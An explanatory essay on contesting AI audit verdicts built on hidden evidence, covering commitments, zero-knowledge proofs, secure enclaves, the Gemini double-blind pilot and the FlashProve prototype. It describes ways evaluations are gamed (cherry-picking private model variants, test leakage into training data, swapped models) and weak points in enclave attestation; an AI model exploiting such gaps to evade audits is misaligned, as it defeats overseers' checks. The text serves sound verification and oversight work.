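# Can a verdict be contested when its evidence is hidden? Privacy-preserving audits, secret evidence and AI oversight

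## What does it take to contest a verdict?

An audit of an AI system checks whether the system meets a stated requirement. An auditor might test whether a chatbot refuses to help with a bombing, or whether a bank's credit model applied the same formula to every applicant. The outcome is a verdict, which is the result of applying a rule to evidence, such as "pass", "denied" or "security risk". Verdicts often affect people who had no part in producing them. A regulator may allow a product onto the market based on a verdict, and a family may lose a mortgage because of one.

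In a traditional audit, the auditor sees the evidence and everyone else has to trust the auditor. Computer scientists have built privacy-preserving audits, which let people check a result without seeing the evidence. Some use zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Others use secure enclaves, hardware that runs approved code on encrypted data that even the machine's operator should be unable to read.

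In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside evaluators had tested one of Google DeepMind's commercial language models inside an enclave. The test questions came from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, and from Singapore's AI safety institute. AVERI, a non-profit institute for AI auditing, ran the MLCommons test. The evaluators never saw the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and Google never saw the questions. The technical report, *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), describes the system at length but gives no score.

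Such machinery can show that certain steps took place, but that does not mean anyone can dispute the outcome. Contesting a verdict means disputing it before someone who can change it, with a real chance of showing that it is wrong. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), a report on automated decisions in American government, defines contestability as "the ability to effectively challenge a decision", and most of the difficulty is in making the challenge effective.

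### Four places to go wrong

A verdict has a rule, some evidence, and a step that applies the rule to the evidence. In an invented example, a regulator requires a language model to refuse at least 98% of 1,000 harmful requests. The tester has sealed the requests and shows them to nobody, not even the company. The model refuses 985, and the tester publishes only the word "pass".

Here the rule is the 98% threshold. The evidence is the requests, the model's answers, and a label on each answer marking whether it counts as a refusal. Applying the rule means counting the labels and comparing the count with 980. The case is invented but realistic. AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark, has 12,000 public practice prompts in each language and, according to MLCommons, another 12,000 private ones for the official test. MLCommons publishes the result as a grade on a five-step scale from Poor to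 Excellent.

The calculation behind a verdict can be wrong. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, imagine a woman called Aisha whose bank turns down her mortgage application because her debts are too high for her income. The bank may have used the wrong formula for the debt-to-income ratio. In the refusal test, a faulty script might drop some answers or count others twice. Landau and colleagues add a human error, in which an official misreads the machine's unclear recommendation. Anyone who can rerun the calculation will find a mistake of this sort.

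The evidence can be false or incomplete. Aisha's bank may have divided correctly but used last year's salary. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) point out in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that a lender's file may hold duplicate entries, or court records that belong to a stranger with the same name. A safety test can have the same problem because its labels are judgements. AILuminate uses a group of language models to label answers, and people rate a small percentage as a check. In *AILuminate*, Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) list uncertainty in that grader among the benchmark's limitations. The invented model passed by five refusals. If six of its 985 "refusals" were really a polite apology followed by the recipe, the true count is 979 and the verdict should have been "fail", which even an honest count of the labels would not reveal.

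It is harder to check whether evidence is complete than whether it is true, because when something has been left out, nothing on the record looks wrong. The company might have submitted a more cautious version of the model than the one it sells. Someone might have run the test several times and kept the best result. Trask and colleagues cite a laboratory that tested 27 private variants of its model on a public leaderboard and published the top scorer.

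A rule can give the wrong result in a particular case even when the calculation is correct and the evidence is true. Huang and Grote's example is Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model flags as likely to develop chronic fatigue. Vegan diets often lack iron, so the pattern is sound in general. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron, so the reasoning behind the prediction does not apply to him. Freiesleben and colleagues call a fact overruling evidence if adding it to the features the system uses would change the decision. They also prove that, if predictions are as good as the available facts allow, considering more facts never raises the expected number of wrong decisions, which is a good argument for letting people add facts to their files.

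A bad fit can be hard to distinguish from incomplete evidence. One workable way to tell them apart is to ask whether the rule would use the missing fact. A lost salary record is a gap in the evidence because the bank's rule counts salary, whereas thalassaemia is a problem of fit because the hospital's model has no field for it. The refusal test would have a problem of fit if the company sold its model only to poison-control centres, whose staff routinely have to ask about lethal doses.

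Last, the rule may be inadequate, meaning that it fails to achieve its purpose even when applied correctly. The invented model answered fifteen harmful requests, and it would pass whether those answers were slips scattered over many topics or detailed information about nerve agents. A test made of single questions also misses anything that emerges only over a long conversation. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge this limit in AILuminate and add that "no evaluation system can guarantee safety".

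There is also a statistical weakness. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from the Canadian government, recommends that nearly every evaluation report a confidence interval, the range of scores to expect if the tester repeated the test with different but similar questions. For 83 successes out of 100, the guide gives an interval of 74% to 89%. A standard calculation for 985 out of 1,000 gives roughly 97.5% to 99.1%, which extends below the 98% threshold. A model that refuses 97.8% of such requests in the long run would pass a new test of this kind more than a third of the time. Whether this is a defect depends on what the regulator wanted the 98% to guarantee.

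A challenge to the adequacy of a standard has a different audience from the other complaints. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately exclude it and hold decision makers only to the standards they already profess. This has a practical advantage, because a bank that wants to lend to people who will repay has its own reasons to listen to an applicant who can show that she would. Someone who thinks the standard is wrong cannot appeal to it and has to persuade whoever wrote the rule, who may not be the body that applied it.

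### What a challenge needs

An explanation can help someone understand a decision without giving them the means to contest it, though explanations are often offered as the remedy for opaque decisions. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) describes a loan applicant who learns that the lender refused her for "insufficient credit history and high debt-to-income ratio". She now understands the decision but cannot check the figures, try different ones, or see how the lender treated people like her. The lender chose what to tell her and presented the matter as closed.

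People are also commonly offered recourse, which is advice on how to get a better result next time. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved her loan if her income had been $5,000 higher. Recourse is based on the assumption that the decision was right, whereas people contest a decision because they suspect it was wrong. If Aisha's bank has her salary wrong, telling her to earn more is useless. Such advice can expose an error by chance, for instance if she is told to reach a debt ratio that she knows she already meets. But Huang and Grote observe that it is much easier to catch wrong inputs by showing applicants their records and asking whether they are correct.

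Stewart's taxonomy of how contestation fails yields five things a challenger needs: reasons, evidence, a forum, a standard of success, and a remedy. Each is of little use without the ones before it. The challenger needs reasons to know what to dispute, and evidence to find out whether the dispute has merit. The forum has to include someone with the power to change the result. Without a standard, that person can reject any complaint at will, and without a remedy a successful complaint changes nothing, as when a credit bureau admits an error but leaves the record as it was. In the refusal test, a challenger has only the published rule and the word "pass", which give her a minimal reason and no evidence.

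How much a challenger must show deserves more attention than it usually gets, because secrecy makes some standards much harder to meet than others. Huang and Grote distinguish a "triggering standard", which requires enough evidence to start a review, from an "overturn standard", which requires enough to reverse the decision. They adopt the triggering standard for their own definition. Suppose a researcher writes 500 harmful requests, and the publicly available model answers 30 of them, a refusal rate of 94%. That looks like a decent case for reviewing the model's "pass". It is far from enough to overturn it, because her requests may be harder than the sealed ones, and she cannot identify any sealed answer that the tester mislabelled. Under a triggering standard she has a chance, provided that the reviewer can see the sealed requests and answers.

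Some recent proposals for AI auditing include a forum for contesting findings. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) would give an audited company a defined opportunity to respond to the findings, and would send technical disputes to a skilled panel, which would receive the relevant parts of the record. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), the people whose work the auditors examined, or their managers, may appeal to a review board, which can consult notes or a recording of the audit meeting. Any constraints the audit imposed stay in force during the appeal unless the company has already fixed the problem. That scheme also allows outcomes other than pass and fail, including "Appeal Pending" and "Unable to Assess", so an auditor with too little evidence doesn't have to reach a conclusion.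 Both proposals describe a hearing for the audited side, which leaves open who else might want one.

### Who is challenging

When a lender refuses a loan, the applicant is both the party judged and the person affected. In an audit of an AI company, the company is judged but other people are affected, and an outsider may think a favourable verdict is undeserved. Their questions differ enough that an arrangement that satisfies one of them may do nothing for the others.

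The company would not contest a "pass", though its engineers would like to know which fifteen requests got through. If the count had been 979 and the verdict "fail", the company would ask to see the 21 requests that its model answered. It would want to know whether each was really harmful or one was a chemistry student's homework, whether the grader mistook a safe answer for a dangerous one, and whether the tester loaded the right version. Under sealed testing, the company cannot answer any of these questions from its own knowledge. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that in the Gemini pilot, Google DeepMind could see neither the evaluators' prompts nor its own model's responses. Sealed testing thus keeps secrets from the company as well, although discussions of secret algorithms tend to present the company as the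 one keeping them.

The person affected might be a woman whose former partner used the model to learn how to track her phone. She would ask whether the sealed requests included anything of that kind, whether it was among the fifteen, and whether the tester examined the version he used. An average over 1,000 requests does not help her, because she needs to know about one of them. European data protection law gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions about them, but the verdict was about a product, and no automated decision was made about her.

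An outsider, such as a researcher, a journalist or a rival firm, would ask who wrote the requests, how hard they were, how the tester graded the answers, how many runs there were, and why the pass mark was 98% instead of 99.9%. Nobody inside the process has much reason to ask these questions after a "pass", since the company is content and the tester has signed off. If the verdict is too generous, an outsider is probably the only one who will say so. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that the people who bear the consequences of the most advanced AI systems have "little ability to scrutinize or contest" the outcomes.

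Huang and Grote's definition of contestability would exclude the outsider. They reserve the term for individuals who want a decision about themselves revoked. They treat whether an institution should use a model at all as a question of "justification", in which experts give assurance to the public. That division is sensible for loans but works less well for a safety audit, where the quality of the experts' assurance is in dispute. The wider sense of contesting, open to all three challengers, is therefore more useful here.

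### Why the evidence stays hidden

None of these challengers has an automatic claim to see everything, because the reasons for secrecy are often good ones.

Trade secrets are the most familiar reason for hiding evidence. A leading model's weights take an enormous investment to produce, and anyone who stole a copy would have the model and any dangerous abilities it has. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received a leading company's unencrypted weights merely so that a benchmark could stay private. Personal data is another reason. When Stewart's loan applicant asks how the lender treated similar people, she is asking about other people's finances. Someone who can ask a model enough questions may also be able to infer sensitive information from the answers, or reconstruct the model, without opening any files.

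National security and public safety are further reasons to keep evidence hidden. Tests of whether a model helps with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons may contain detailed questions with correct answers, and publishing them would amount to publishing instructions. A full report on how testers got around a model's safeguards would likewise show others how to do it. ISED advises evaluators to keep such material from the public and to share it with vetted recipients where there is a legitimate need.

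The remaining reason applies only to tests, which lose their value once the party being tested has seen them. Isaac and colleagues compare this to a student who sees the exam paper in advance and whose perfect score then means nothing. With language models this can happen by accident, because published questions end up in the text on which developers train later models. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of such leakage for roughly half of the 31 models it examined. Publishing only a sample of the questions gives limited protection, since a developer can generate endless variations on the sample and train on those. ISED therefore thinks evaluators must withhold a large proportion of a test set to reduce the risk substantially.

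These reasons justify hiding evidence from different people. Trade secrecy is a reason to keep a company's files from its rivals, but not from the company itself. Test security is mainly a reason to hide the test from the company. Privacy protects Aisha's file from strangers and doesn't justify the bank hiding it from her. Dangerous instructions should be kept from the public, but a specialist with the right clearance can read them. It is therefore hard to find evidence that nobody may see, and a claim of secrecy that bars every challenger deserves suspicion. Organisations also have less respectable motives for secrecy, since an exposed error can damage trust in them or lead to a lawsuit. Landau and colleagues recommend that the American government stop its contractors from using trade secrecy claims to frustrate challenges.

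Good reasons for hiding the requests don't justify hiding everything about them. ISED suggests that evaluators who cannot release a dataset should still describe how they built and validated it, and perhaps publish some synthetic examples. The tester in the invented case could release the count of 985, the grading method and the share of answers that a human checked without revealing any requests. Whether to release the topics of the fifteen failures is harder to decide, because they would help the outsider judge the "pass" but also show an attacker where the model is weak.

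## How can an audit prove a rule was followed without showing the evidence?

In the invented refusal test, the public must trust the tester's claim that the model refused at least 980 of the 1,000 requests. Cryptography can replace much of that trust with something an outsider can check on an ordinary computer. The method uses a commitment, which fixes the evidence in advance, and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the fixed evidence satisfies the rule.

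### Sealing the evidence

A commitment lets the owner of a file publicly fix its contents without revealing them. Most versions rely on a hash function H, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing one character of the file gives an unrelated string, and nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the file. To commit to a file m, its owner picks a long random number r, computes C = H(m, r) and publishes C. To open the commitment, the owner reveals m and r, so that anyone can recompute H(m, r) and check that it matches C.

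A commitment has to be hiding, meaning that C reveals nothing useful about m, and binding, meaning that the owner cannot find a different file that fits the same C. The random number is needed for hiding. If a tester sealed a one-word label by hashing the word alone, anyone could hash "refusal" and "answer" and see which hash matched. With a long random number mixed in, a guesser would also have to try every possible number.

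Binding is only useful if the parties seal things in the right order. A company that publishes the seal on its model before seeing the test requests cannot then retrain that model to pass them. If it seals the model after seeing the requests, the seal proves very little. The tester also has to seal the requests before it knows which model it is testing, or it could swap hard requests for easy ones.

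A tester can also seal each request separately and combine the seals by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one short string represents all 1,000 requests. This structure is called a Merkle tree. The tester could later open request 417 and use about ten extra hashes to show that it belonged to the original set, while the other 999 stay sealed. Some proposals for challenging a sealed verdict depend on this kind of partial opening.

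### Proving something about a sealed file

Opening a commitment reveals all of its contents. A zero-knowledge proof lets the owner, or "prover", convince a "verifier" that one fact about the contents is true without revealing anything else about them.

A common illustration uses two balls. Ana says that one is red and one is green, but they look identical to Ben, who is colour-blind. He puts them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and Ana tells him whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, she is right every time, but if they don't, she can only guess, and her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben is convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

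The game has the three properties that define a zero-knowledge proof:

- Completeness: if the statement is true, an honest prover can convince the verifier.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, a cheating prover will almost certainly fail.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true. Ben always knew whether he had swapped the balls, so he could have written out a perfect record of the game without Ana, and her answers cannot have taught him anything about which ball is which.

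To apply the idea to something more complicated than balls, cryptographers write the claim as a relation R(x, w). The statement x is public, and the witness w is the hidden data that makes it true. R is a check that a computer could run on x and w, and it returns 1 if w makes x true. The prover shows that it knows a w for which R(x, w) = 1.

The proof must show that the prover knows a suitable file, because a proof that one merely exists would be worthless. There are endlessly many possible files and a limited number of short strings, so for practically any seal some other file would also fit, even though nobody could ever find it. Practical systems prove that the prover has the file, assuming that the prover's computing power is within realistic limits.

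Software turns the calculation into a long list of equations, roughly one for each addition or multiplication. The prover writes down every intermediate value in a redundant code, so that one false value spoils a large part of it, and seals the result. The verifier then checks a few places chosen at random, which would almost certainly expose a cheat. Random masking keeps the opened places from revealing the data. The prover can also choose the places by hashing the seal, whose output it cannot steer in its favour, so the verifier doesn't have to take part live. The proof is then a single file that anyone can check at any time. Cryptographers call a short proof of this kind a zkSNARK.

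### The refusal test, step by step

Whoever builds the proof must hold the whole witness. Suppose for now that the tester gives the company the requests after both sides have sealed their files, so that the evidence is hidden only from the public.

The company seals its model M, including the settings and the random seed that it will use to generate answers, and publishes the seal C_M. The tester seals the list of requests T and publishes C_T. They also publish the grading program G, which gives 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else. The company then runs the model on each request q_i, collects the answers a_i and builds a proof. The statement x consists of the two seals, the grader and the threshold of 980. The witness w consists of the model, the requests, the answers and the random numbers used for sealing. R(x, w) = 1 exactly when:

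- M, with its random number, opens C_M;
- T, with its random number, opens C_T;
- a_i = M(q_i) for every i from 1 to 1,000;
- G(q_1, a_1) + … + G(q_1000, a_1000) ≥ 980.

A researcher who downloads the statement and the proof can run the verifier herself. If it accepts, she knows that the sealed model reached the threshold on the sealed test under that grader. A script that dropped some answers or counted others twice could not have produced a valid proof, so she can rule out errors in the calculation without rerunning it. She does not learn the exact count, which was 985. She also does not learn whether the grader was any good, and if it wasn't, the verdict could be unsound even though the proof is valid.

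How much the public learns depends on how the parties write the statement. They could prove "exactly 985" instead of "at least 980". If the tester had labelled the requests by topic before sealing them, the parties could also prove that none of the failures concerned nerve agents. Someone who wants more detail can therefore ask for a more specific statement without asking to see any of the requests.

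The verdict applies only to the weights sealed under C_M, but the company may be running different weights next month. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS* (2024) combines a proof of how a hidden model performed on a test with a procedure for checking that later answers come from the same weights. It demonstrates the method on several kinds of model, up to small transformers (the type of network behind language models). *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a meeting about AI verification, singles out proof of which version is running as both technically feasible and commercially useful. With such proof, an auditor could tell whether the model in service is the one that outsiders evaluated or a modified version. In the refusal test, any update to the weights would need a new seal, and the old "pass" would not cover it.

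### How the idea reached AI audits

Lawyers and computer scientists were proposing sealed rules before chatbots needed auditing. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) considered computerised decisions such as whom a tax authority audits or who gets a visa, and argued that publishing the source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. Someone who reads the code still cannot tell whether the agency ran that code in her case, and publishing it may help others game the system.

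"Accountable Algorithms" proposes a way to prove procedural regularity, meaning that an agency applied the same announced rule in every case, whether or not the rule is a good one. The agency seals its rule before it decides any cases. With each decision, it supplies a proof that applying the sealed rule to that person's data gave that outcome. A court or other oversight body could still demand to see the rule.

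One of their examples, the American diversity visa lottery, shows why random choices need special care. An official could run an honest lottery program repeatedly and announce only the draw in which a friend won. To prevent this, the official can be made to seal a secret number beforehand and combine it with a public random number that nobody controls, which leaves only one possible draw. Safety testers could use the same technique. If MLCommons sealed its 12,000 private prompts and let a public draw pick 1,000 of them, nobody could accuse it of choosing an easy set for a favoured company.

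*Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) looks for the same problem across the law. Shafi Goldwasser, one of its co-authors, helped invent zero-knowledge proofs in the 1980s. A verification dilemma arises when someone can prove a fact only by exposing information that is harmful to expose. A borrower hands over private records to qualify for a loan. A firm shows its technology to a possible partner, who may walk away and copy it. A regulator who reveals how its detection software works teaches people how to evade it. A tester with a secret set of requests is in nearly the same position. The law often lets the injured party sue afterwards, but many people cannot afford to. A zero-knowledge proof would prevent the injury, because it reveals nothing except that the fact is true.

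Later work tried to fit the proofs into the way companies build and run models. Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri (2025) surveyed the field in *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* and described an emerging framework, ZKMLOps, in which proofs accompany a model from data preparation to daily use. A regulator could then check compliance at each stage without receiving the model or the data. They found that most research dealt with inference (running a finished model) and far less with data preparation or training.

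That gap matters because many rules are about how a developer built a model. A rule might forbid training on certain data or cap the computing power for a training run, and a test of the finished model cannot show whether the developer complied with either. The developer would have to seal a training procedure and prove both that it followed the procedure and that specific claims about the computing power it used or the filters it applied to the data are true.

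Proofs about training have to add much less to the cost than proofs about inference, since even doubling the bill for a leading training run would be out of the question. A few per cent is a more realistic ceiling. Proof systems also generally work with whole numbers in a finite range, whereas AI chips round fractions, so a proof may cover only a close approximation of the calculation the chip performed. Proofs about training the largest models are therefore still a research problem, although proofs about inference have recently become much more practical.

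### What a proof costs

In November 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released FlashProve, an open-source prototype for proving which model produced a reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) starts from the problem that a user cannot reliably tell whether a routing service has secretly substituted another model or an attacker has tampered with the text.

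The company tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's 400-billion-parameter model. The provider first commits to the weights. This takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. One Nvidia H100, a graphics processor built for data centres, can then prove about 110 tokens (word fragments) per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 MB, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds without access to the weights.

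FlashProve is a big improvement over earlier systems. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that researchers had proved Maverick's output only once before, taking 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. An older system took up to 15 minutes to prove a run of a 13-billion-parameter model.

Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, attributes the speed to several design choices. Maverick is a "mixture of experts" that uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token, and the work of proving grows with that number rather than with the model's full size. The weights pass through the processor in pieces, so a single chip is enough. The system also proves requests in batches after the model has replied. A batch of 24 takes a little under four minutes, but the rate for a single request drops to about 17 tokens per second.

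At these speeds, an audit is practical. If each of the 1,000 requests in the refusal test used the full 1,024 tokens, one H100 could prove all the answers in about two and a half hours. The proofs would take up 19 GB, and checking them one after another would take under five hours. But they would establish only that the answers came from the sealed model. FlashProve hides the weights from a checker who already has the request and the reply. To convince the public without revealing the requests or replies, the parties would need a further proof covering the grading and the count.

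Proving every reply would be far too expensive for a commercial service, because proving a reply takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as generating it. Random checks would cost much less. If customers asked for proofs of one reply in every thousand, the provider would need only 7% to 10% more GPU time. Suppose a provider secretly sends 1% of its traffic to a cheaper model. A customer who picks 300 past replies at random and demands a proof for each would catch the provider about 95% of the time, as long as it couldn't predict which replies she would pick.

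FlashProve also caps each request at 1,024 tokens, which rules out long conversations and agents that work through a task over many steps. The company describes the release as "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda". A rival start-up, Attestable, announced a system with a 16,000-token window in August 2026. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Attestable labels its speed figures as alpha results, and that the system replaces the model's matrix multiplications with whole-number versions.

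The software could also contain mistakes. Claude helped to write FlashProve, and Claude's choices can be hard to audit. The team therefore stated the main security guarantees in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a mathematical proof. They also wrote a slow verifier in Lean as a reference for the fast one, and the two agreed on every test proof. But Pogorelec explains that Anthropic does not promise that the technical paper, the Lean version and the running code describe the same system. Someone therefore has to read the Lean statements and compare the three.

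No part of the program that generates the proofs has been formally verified. A sound verifier will reject a false proof however it was made, so the person checking a reply has less reason to worry than the company, which relies on the program to keep its weights secret.

### When each side has a secret

The step-by-step version of the refusal test let the company see the requests, which the original example did not allow. An ordinary zero-knowledge proof needs one prover who holds the entire witness, but here the company has the model and the tester has the test. Either the company builds the proof and sees a test it could later train on, or the tester builds it and the company has to hand over its weights.

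A secure enclave avoids this problem by giving both secrets to a machine that neither side can look inside. Trask and colleagues explain how it works. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to derive a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory, and it destroys the key when the enclave stops. A data centre technician who read the memory directly would find only scrambled data.

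Attestation lets the tester check what the machine will do with her requests, which she can't do with encryption alone. As the enclave starts up, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control. The chip signs the resulting list of hashes and sends it to both parties. They check the signature, make sure the list is fresh, and compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed to. They send their data only after these checks pass.

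A hash shows that some fixed program is running, but not what the program does. The design calls for public source code that always compiles to exactly the same file. Anyone can then rebuild the software and compare the hashes, and one honest person who finds a mismatch can expose a substitution. The chip's lowest layers are closed, however, so users have to trust Intel or AMD for those.

For the refusal test, the approved program would also need to begin by checking the weights and requests against the published seals C_M and C_T, because the attestation covers the software but not the data that arrives later. The program could then run the model, grade the answers, count the refusals and release only the word "pass", signed with a key that the attestation report identifies. This would produce nearly the same public statement as the zero-knowledge proof, with less than 5% extra computing.

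The saving requires a different kind of trust. A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics and a correct verifier, while an enclave is safe as long as the chip's secrets stay hidden and the chip manufacturer and data centre operator do not conspire against the user. Trask and colleagues state explicitly that this still requires some trust.

Some commercial services already make this trade. Microsoft runs one with a published policy that specifies the approved versions of the model, the supporting software and the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model). Outsiders can check the attestation against that policy. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the service and proposes a similar arrangement for public bodies that use AI to help judge grant applications.

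### How the Gemini pilot worked

The double-blind evaluation of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in August 2026 used an enclave this way, with real secrets on both sides. A 2024 trial by Anthropic and the British government's AI safety institute used only public material. It ran GPT-2, an old and freely available model, on five rows of a public biology dataset.

AVERI's run used prompts from AILuminate's reserve set, which no model had ever processed. These prompts covered chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI safety institute brought its own prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful specifically in Singapore. The prompts and the weights entered an enclave on Google's cloud over encrypted connections. Only AVERI could decrypt the answers to its prompts, and its staff graded them. The attestation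 could therefore support a claim about how the answers were produced, but the grades depended on AVERI's judgement.

OpenMined's PySyft software managed the exchange. Each side submitted its files and code, and nothing could run until both had approved it. The party that started the enclave could switch it off but had no other special power.

Approval is harder when the code is secret. The code that runs Google's model contains trade secrets, and an evaluator's grading code may too. But any program is made up of small operations, and the smallest, such as adding two arrays of numbers, aren't secret. The designers therefore let a company black out the sensitive parts of its code, provided that those parts use only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data over a network. A tool checks the hidden parts against the list, and the enclave attests to the check. The evaluator can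 then approve code she can't read, knowing that it can't send her prompts elsewhere.

Code built entirely from harmless arithmetic cannot leak the evaluator's prompts, but it could still calculate a different answer from the one a paying customer would get. She needs a separate reason to believe that the hidden code runs the commercial model faithfully.

In the pilot, even the protection for the prompts was incomplete. Gemini's code included Google's own versions of some operations, and replacing them with open-source equivalents would have taken too much engineering work. Trask and colleagues report that, as a result, "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted". AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement, so for part of the code it had to rely on the enclave's other barriers and on Google's good faith.

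The operating system inside the enclave was another weak point. Its source code is public, Google publishes the expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build includes private signing keys, so an independent expert cannot compile the source and get an identical file. Rebuilding is supposed to confirm that the published hashes match the public source, and that check was not fully available for the operating system.

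Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report, although the general design has each participant verify the report for itself so that nobody has to rely on anyone else's conclusion. In the pilot, Google owned both the model under test and the cloud, and ran the service that verified the enclave. A cloud company usually has little reason to conspire against its customer, but that reassurance is weaker when the customer is trying to keep a test secret from that same company. Nothing suggests that Google looked at the prompts, but if it had wanted to, the evaluators would have been relying partly on Google's own services to warn them. Using a different cloud provider, or a verification service run by somebody else, would largely remove this problem, and the team plans further work on the security gaps.

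The pilot's running costs were modest, and most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review. The pilot fit on a single H100 GPU, but the largest models have trillions of parameters and would need many enclaves linked by encrypted connections. The team hopes that checking an attestation will eventually be as easy as glancing at the padlock icon in a web browser.

AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. Outsiders have neither a score nor a pass mark, so the pilot gave them no verdict on Gemini's safety to check or dispute.

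## What can still be wrong when the proof is valid?

Suppose a researcher downloads the proof for the refusal test and runs the verifier, which accepts it, but she still thinks the model is unsafe. Although the company built the proof from every request and answer, it follows from the definition of zero knowledge that she won't find anything in the file to support her view.

### Why the proof gives a challenger no new grounds

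Cryptographers define zero knowledge using a simulator, a program that receives only the public statement and must produce a proof that looks real. If such a program exists, real proofs cannot reveal secrets, because the simulator had none to put in. Whatever someone can feasibly compute from the proof, they can therefore also feasibly compute from the statement itself, as Goldreich explains in the tutorial *Zero-Knowledge*.

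The simulator needs an advantage that real provers lack, because otherwise anyone could use it to fool a real verifier and proofs would be worthless. When Ben writes an imaginary record of the ball game, he decides on each swap before he writes Ana's answer. For a proof that picks its spot checks by hashing, theorists let the simulator set the hash function's outputs, which a real company can't do. The simulator then knows which places the verifier will check and has to make only those look right.

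Take any fact that would help the researcher, such as "one of the failures concerned nerve agents". Suppose she has a procedure D for working it out from the statement x, the proof π and whatever else she knows, z.

1. The simulator S turns x alone into an imitation proof, S(x).
2. No efficient procedure can tell S(x) from π, except with a negligible advantage ε. If D gave the right answer noticeably more often on real proofs than on imitations, D would itself be a way of telling them apart. So |Pr[D(x, π, z) is right] − Pr[D(x, S(x), z) is right]| ≤ ε.
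3. The simulator never saw the requests or the answers. If D is right when it runs on S(x), it must be relying on x and z.
4. She could therefore have worked out the fact just as well from the verdict and her own knowledge, without opening the proof.

*Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, an early paper in the field, compares the verifier to someone "just told by a trusted oracle" that the claim holds. A valid proof therefore rules out the complaint that the tester miscounted, without giving the person contesting the verdict grounds for any other complaint.

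The argument holds only if the statement is true and D runs within realistic limits on computing power. The definition doesn't cover proofs of false statements. Soundness should prevent those, but if a bug let one through, the file might contain traces of the problem. The limit on computing power means that evidence that is unreadable today might become readable in several decades. In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018) contrast this computational secrecy with "perfect" secrecy, which would hold against unlimited computing power and which they think particularly suits national security.

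Collecting many proofs could also expose some of the hidden evidence. Goldreich notes that zero knowledge survives when proofs are run one after another but can fail when many are run in parallel, although some systems are safe even then.

A valid proof can also leak what it is meant to hide if it is not zero-knowledge. *Sable* (2026) describes a system for proving a language model's output, but the system's main proof reveals some information about the intermediate calculations. That is acceptable for models whose weights are public. For a closed model, proofs that repeatedly reopened the sealed weights without hiding them would leak the model after about 20,000 proofs. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) avoids this limit by applying a fresh mask in each proof to everything that depends on the weights.

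Secure enclaves rely on hardware instead of this theorem, but they can leave a challenger in much the same position. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a device that would guarantee to the developer and the evaluator that each learns only the final result from the other. The general design that Trask and colleagues describe gives the evaluator only aggregate metrics, although the Gemini pilot let AVERI read the answers.

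### Where else she can find grounds

The simulator argument covers one proof of one statement, and the researcher could ask for proof of a more specific statement. Frankle and colleagues' system, designed for secret surveillance orders in American courts, lets the courts adjust how much a proof reveals. A law enforcement agency that asks a technology company for someone's data could prove that the email address in its request matches the one in a particular sealed order. If that reveals too much, the agency could prove only that the address matches the one in some order from the past month. A more specific statement gives a challenger more to dispute, but whoever holds the evidence has to agree to prove it.

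She could also wait for the evidence to come out. Under the same proposal, a judge who signs a secret order posts a commitment to it on a public ledger that nobody can edit, along with the date its secrecy ends. Many such orders now stay secret indefinitely because the courts forget about them. Once the posted date passes, anyone could ask for the order and use the commitment to check that the released document is the original. MIT News explains that if the court refuses, the refusal becomes known. A safety tester could likewise promise to reveal its requests once it stops using them, though by then the company may have stopped selling the model.

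Third, the researcher can send the model a new request of her own and demand a proof that the reply came from the weights sealed under C_M. If the reply is dangerous, the company cannot claim that a different version produced it. She learns something about the sealed model this way, but nothing about the sealed test.

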